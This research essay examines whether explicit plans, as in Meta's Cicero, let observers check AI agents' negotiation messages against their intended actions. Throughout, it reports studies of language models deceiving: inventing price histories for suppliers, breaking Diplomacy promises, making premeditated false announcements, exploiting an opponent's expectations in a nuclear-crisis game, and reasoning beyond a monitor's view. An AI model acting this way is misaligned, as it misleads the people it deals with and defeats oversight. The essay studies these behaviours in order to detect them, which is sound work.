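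Anyone who knows the rules of Diplomacy can read an intent such as A MUN - BUR. The wider logs are only partly understandable. Their probabilities have a clear meaning, but their scores come without reasons, and there are a great many of both. With 35 candidate actions for each of seven players, one planning cycle produces 245 probabilities. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages a game, so a new cycle for each message would produce about 70,000 probabilities a game. An observer would need software to find the few that mattered, such as those behind a promise that Cicero was close to breaking.

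## Whether explicit intents can make other agents' communication readable

Cicero's plans were easy to read largely because Diplomacy players negotiate mostly about a limited set of legal orders, and everyone sees those orders a few minutes later. An agent that haggles over prices or manages a software project works under different conditions. Many recent agents are also general-purpose language models with no separate planner, and they write their plans in words, if at all.

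### What Cicero's method needs

Meta's design depended on four things:

- **A closed list of actions.** The rules fix what each order does, so a plan made of orders means the same to the planner, the dialogue model and an observer.
- **A planner separate from the writer.** The planner must be able to compare actions, and it must choose one before the writing starts.
- **Many human messages paired with later actions.** Meta had about 12.9 million messages and the orders that followed them.
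- **A way to check text against the plan.** Cicero's intent-correspondence filter used a model that predicts orders from a conversation.

The list of actions matters most because the other requirements depend on it. Without a list, a planner has no definite options to choose from, and nobody can label a message with an action or check the message against that action.

Paired messages are less necessary than they were in 2022. Cicero's dialogue model had to learn from labelled examples how people word a plan, whereas a current language model can write a message from a plan in its instructions. Human data would still help a planner predict how people will respond.

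### Buying a bicycle and running a software project

Price bargaining meets most of these requirements. Suppose an agent is buying a used bicycle that is worth $180 to its user, and the seller is asking for $200. The agent can offer a price, accept, refuse or walk away. A planner could compare offers with a short calculation, using invented numbers here:

| Offer | Chance that the seller accepts | Gain if the seller accepts | Expected gain |
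|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 40% | $30 | $12.00 |
| $160 | 65% | $20 | $13.00 |
| $170 | 85% | $10 | $8.50 |

The planner chooses $160, and the language model writes, "Would you take 160 if I pick it up tonight?" A simple program can find the number in the message and compare it with the plan. An observer can also redo the planner's calculation, which was impossible with the scores from Cicero's value model. The planner would need a source for the chances of acceptance, such as records of past sales.

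Suitable conversations exist, but there are far fewer than for Diplomacy. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues used 6,682 dialogues in which people bargained over items from 1,402 advertisements.

However, the planned price covers only part of what a buyer might write. "160 is the most I can pay" would match the planned offer, although the bicycle is worth $180 to the user. The record would also have to include the planner's upper limit to show that this claim is false. "I saw the same model for 140 yesterday" is harder to check, because nothing in the plan corresponds to it.

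Current agents do make up such claims. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a test in which three language models each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tried to earn as much as possible. All three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, calculated fake price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. Software could check the claims about agreed terms against earlier messages. But if the plan recorded only the next offer, a message that backed the offer with a fake price history would still match the plan.

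Suppose an agent runs a software project and writes to other teams about it. It can edit any file, run any command and contact anyone. A developer could list general actions such as "edit a file", but the content of the edit is what matters, and it could be almost anything.

| Requirement | Diplomacy | Price bargaining | Running a software project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of actions | Yes | Mostly | No |
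| Separate planner | Yes, with a trained value model | Yes, and a simple calculation may be enough | Difficult, because most choices have no clear score |
| Messages paired with actions | Millions of messages | Thousands of dialogues | Many messages and edits, but no standard notation to link them |
| Check of text against plan | A model that predicts orders | A program that finds the price | Possible only for specific claims |

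If the agent writes "I'll make the login page safer by Friday", the promise is hard to check because no exact set of edits would keep or break it. "I won't delete the customer database" is much easier to check. A developer could therefore require explicit intents only for a short list of serious actions, such as deleting data, spending money or releasing a new version. These are also the actions an overseer is likely to care about most.

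The method is even less useful when the message is itself the action. An agent that gives advice, for example, may make no later move to compare with what it wrote.

### Earlier systems that planned before writing

Developers of bargaining programs separated plans from wording several years before Cicero. He, Chen and colleagues did so because networks that learned strategy and language together struggled with both. In a dialogue they present as typical, one such network gave in to the human too easily.

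Their alternative reduced each message to a coarse dialogue act, a short label for its main function. For example, "How about 150?" became propose(price=150). The program learned a strategy for choosing these labels, then filled in the open-ended parts of each reply by retrieving existing text that fit the whole conversation.

The label propose(price=150) is easy to read, but it leaves out the arguments that come with an offer. Someone selling a bicycle might justify the price by describing its condition, and the label would be the same without that description. Cicero's intents also left out the reasons for a request, which the dialogue model supplied.

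In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) had a model learn its own representations of messages instead of using human-defined labels. The model learned them by predicting the sentences and actions that came next, which separated a message's meaning from its exact words. It could then plan over these representations before choosing its wording.

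This method earned higher rewards and made it more useful to simulate how a conversation might continue. Separating the plan from the wording also let the program improve its decisions through self-play without drifting away from human language. But the learned representations had no names, so an observer would have to investigate what each one meant before they could read the plan.

Cicero combined elements of both approaches. Meta's team, which included Lewis, defined a message by its likely effect on what happened next, as Yarats and Lewis had. But Cicero's plans, like the bargaining labels, used a notation that people already understood.

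### Promises by language models in Diplomacy

Language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports a test of how often four such models kept their promises, with each model playing France in eight games. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another judged whether the orders that followed kept them.

| Model | Defence promises broken | Neutrality promises broken | Joint-attack promises broken | Support promises broken |
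|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Average rates of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. These rates are not comparable with Wongkamjan and colleagues' rates for Cicero, which are shares of messages rather than promises. Kimi K2 promised joint attacks unusually often, but this explains little of the gap between the two models. If Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

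The study suggests that the models broke the promises that would most have limited their freedom. Lack of skill could explain part of this pattern. The game software rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. A model that sincerely promised support but wrote the order incorrectly could seem to have broken its promise on purpose.

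The judging adds more uncertainty. Three versions of the judge agreed on 84% of the 50 messages used to check them, but all three were GPT-4o with different settings. This suggests the judge was fairly consistent but doesn't show whether its judgments were correct.

The agents also kept private diaries, which might help to separate mistakes from planned betrayals. But the promise counts came only from comparing messages with orders, so a broken promise in these games is as ambiguous as one in Cicero's published transcripts.

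Li and colleagues examined the style of language models' messages. They took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had three models reply to the last message in each. The models used a different mix of tactics than people did. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who went on to gain supply centres brought the models closer to human style. But the models gave no orders in this experiment, so it can't show whether a reassuring reply came with a friendly plan.

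### Comparing the plan, the announcement and the action

To tell a planned lie from a change of mind, researchers need a record of the agent's plan from before it sent the message. In the experiment in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model began each round by writing a private plan, including the action it intended to take and what it would announce. It then made a public announcement, read the others' announcements and chose its real action.

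In one of their games, the diner's dilemma, five players each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. A player always does better by ordering the expensive meal, because the others pay most of the extra cost. But each player earns 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal, and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

The private plan makes it possible to sort announcements into the categories that the Cicero transcripts left unclear.

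| Private plan | Announcement | Action | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | The agent kept an honest promise |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | The agent changed its plan |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | The announcement conflicted with the plan |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | The agent planned a lie but kept its word |

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games. They repeated each test 20 times, with five agents playing ten rounds. When all five agents used the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma but only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group.

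The researchers then calculated how many of the broken announcements had already conflicted with the private plan:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that differed from the plan / all broken announcements

This rate was above 90% in the cases where models broke their announcements most often, including for GPT-5.2 and Llama in the diner's dilemma. It was only 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. When GPT-5.2 broke an announcement in that game, it had usually announced its real plan and then chosen something else. Someone reading the private plans could have foreseen most of the broken announcements in the diner's dilemma but very few in the volunteer's dilemma.

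The experiment probably encouraged the models to stick to their plans, because each model had to write down what it would do and what it would say, then was shown that plan again before the announcement and before the final choice. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

Another useful test would be a swap like the one Meta's team made with Cicero's intents. Researchers could change "expensive" to "cheap" in a recorded plan before the model made its announcement. If the announcement and the action stayed the same, the plan would have had little influence on either.

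### When a false announcement does little harm

Agents that often broke their announcements were not always exploiting each other. In the diner's dilemma, groups of five Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, but they did so by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones. They earned an average of 2.99 points, close to the best result for the group. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements almost as often, but they all ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 points each.

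Some models became easier to read with experience. Claude broke all its announcements in the first round of the diner's dilemma, 6% in the second and 12% to 28% in later rounds. When the researchers put one Claude agent with four GPT-5.2 agents, both models at first announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were still making the uncooperative choice of ordering expensive meals, but they announced it truthfully.

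The agents could compare each announcement with the action that followed, and they rated each other's trustworthiness after every round. Cicero's planner had no comparable record of broken promises. A history that everyone can see may therefore make messages more reliable even if nobody reads the private plans, although it did not work for Llama's announcements in the same game.

Mixing models created a different problem. Llama tended to treat announcements as commitments and order cheap meals when the others said they would, but the others ordered expensive ones anyway. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points per round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while they averaged 2.62.

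Letting Llama announce last, after it had seen everyone else's announcements, lowered its score further, to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. An observer with the private plans could have foreseen the problem, but Llama had only the announcements, so the readable plans did not protect it.

### Signals and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026) ran a similar comparison in *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

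The models chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number for severity, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Each model chose its signal and its action in the same step, so a mismatch between them was not the result of a later change of plan.

Signals matched actions about 70% of the time overall. The rate was 72% to 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2, and 50% for Gemini. For Claude, the average hides a large difference between mild and severe actions:

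| Severity of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Part of this pattern comes from sorting the turns by action. Very severe actions leave little room for a more severe signal, so most mismatches in the bottom row had to be cases where Claude did more than it had announced. The fall in matches from 84% to 27% is harder to explain this way. An opponent who learned to trust Claude's signals in the quiet early turns would have been badly prepared for the dangerous ones.

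The purpose of a mismatch is sometimes explicit in the private reasoning. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes Claude's reasoning that its opponent probably expected restraint, and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". A Cicero intent could have recorded the attack, but not the aim of exploiting the opponent's expectations.

Another game shows why the record needs to include the action a model chose as well as the outcome. On its last turn against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled an action with a severity of 725 and chose that same action. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent accidents, and here it replaced GPT-5.2's choice with all-out nuclear war, at 1,000. With only the signal and the outcome on record, this would look like a large deception.

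Payne also found cases where a model's written reasoning was a poor guide to its conclusion. In one, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strategic strike, but it predicted only a nuclear threat. The game ended that turn in all-out nuclear war. Someone reading Gemini's notes would have seen the correct warning but could not have told that Gemini's prediction would disregard it.

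The match rates come from only 21 games, and turns within a game are not independent. Payne selected the quotations from about 780,000 words of reasoning. They are good examples of what private text can reveal, but they cannot show how often it reveals the reason for an action.

### What a written plan can add

A plan written in sentences can explain messages that would look completely honest when compared with a list of actions. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes an example from *Blood on the Clocktower*, a game in which a secret evil team tries to survive votes by the other players. Claude Opus 5.5 controlled the evil team, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, controlled the good team.

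The good players had correctly identified the Demon, the leader of the evil team. One of the Demon's teammates publicly agreed with them and called for his execution. Her private reasoning shows that she wanted the vote to succeed because, if the Demon died, she would take over his role without the good players knowing.

She also suggested that if the game continued after the execution, the players should next execute someone who was on the good team and whose execution would make evil win immediately. A symbolic intent such as "vote to execute the Demon" would have matched her first statement exactly but not represented the trap, which depended on what the other players would conclude later.

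This example shows a kind of purpose that Cicero's intents could not express. Patel picked it from 386 games because it was striking, so it does not indicate how often private reasoning is this informative.

A written plan is useful to an observer only if the model does its planning in writing, and newer models may rely less on writing to plan. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

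If a model can work out a deception without writing it down, a plan that mentions only cooperation is poor evidence that the model's message is honest. Written plans may still help catch some lies, because a plan that describes a deception is evidence of one, especially when the model goes on to carry it out.

### Orders and sentences compared

Both kinds of plan can be faithful to a message, complete or easy to understand, but they tend to fall short in different ways.

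| | Symbolic intent | Written plan |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A MUN - BUR | "Offer Germany support, then attack while its army is away" |
| What it can express | Actions on a fixed list | Reasons, questions, tone and long-term aims |
| Usual source | A separate planner | The model that also writes the message |
| Comparison with the final action | Exact | Exact only if the plan names a specific action |
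| Comparison with the message | Software can do it, with some errors | A person or another model must interpret both texts |
| Main weakness | It leaves out much of a message's purpose | It may leave out or misstate what led to the message |

A clear advantage of Cicero's separate planner was that the dialogue model could not alter the recorded plan to make a misleading message look honest. When one language model writes both the plan and the message, the same fault can affect both.

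Shi and colleagues' experiment already combines the two kinds of plan. Before speaking, each model chose an intended action from the game's list and added two or three sentences of private reasoning. Its public announcement included a stated action as well as text. The researchers could therefore compare the planned, announced and final actions directly, whereas Wongkamjan and colleagues had to extract promises from ordinary English.

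The labels make counting easier, but they don't cover everything in an announcement. A model could label its announcement "cheap" while hinting in the text that its plan might change, so someone would still have to check the text against the label.

The same approach could work for language models in Diplomacy. Before each message, a model would record its intended orders and a short reason for the message, and software would save both with a timestamp. These records would help researchers distinguish failed attempts at support from planned betrayals, which they cannot do with the counts in *Democratizing Diplomacy*.

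A model could still record orders that it did not mean to give. To discourage this, the software could play whichever orders the model recorded last, much as Cicero played the action from its latest plan. The model could revise its orders until the deadline, but each revision would leave a dated entry. To hide an attack behind a false record, it would have to switch orders after its last message, and an observer could look for repeated late switches.

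Shi and colleagues left their agents free to ignore their recorded plans, so their results do not show how well a binding record would work. A binding record would also apply only to the orders. The reason saved with them would still be the model's own account, which the software could not enforce.
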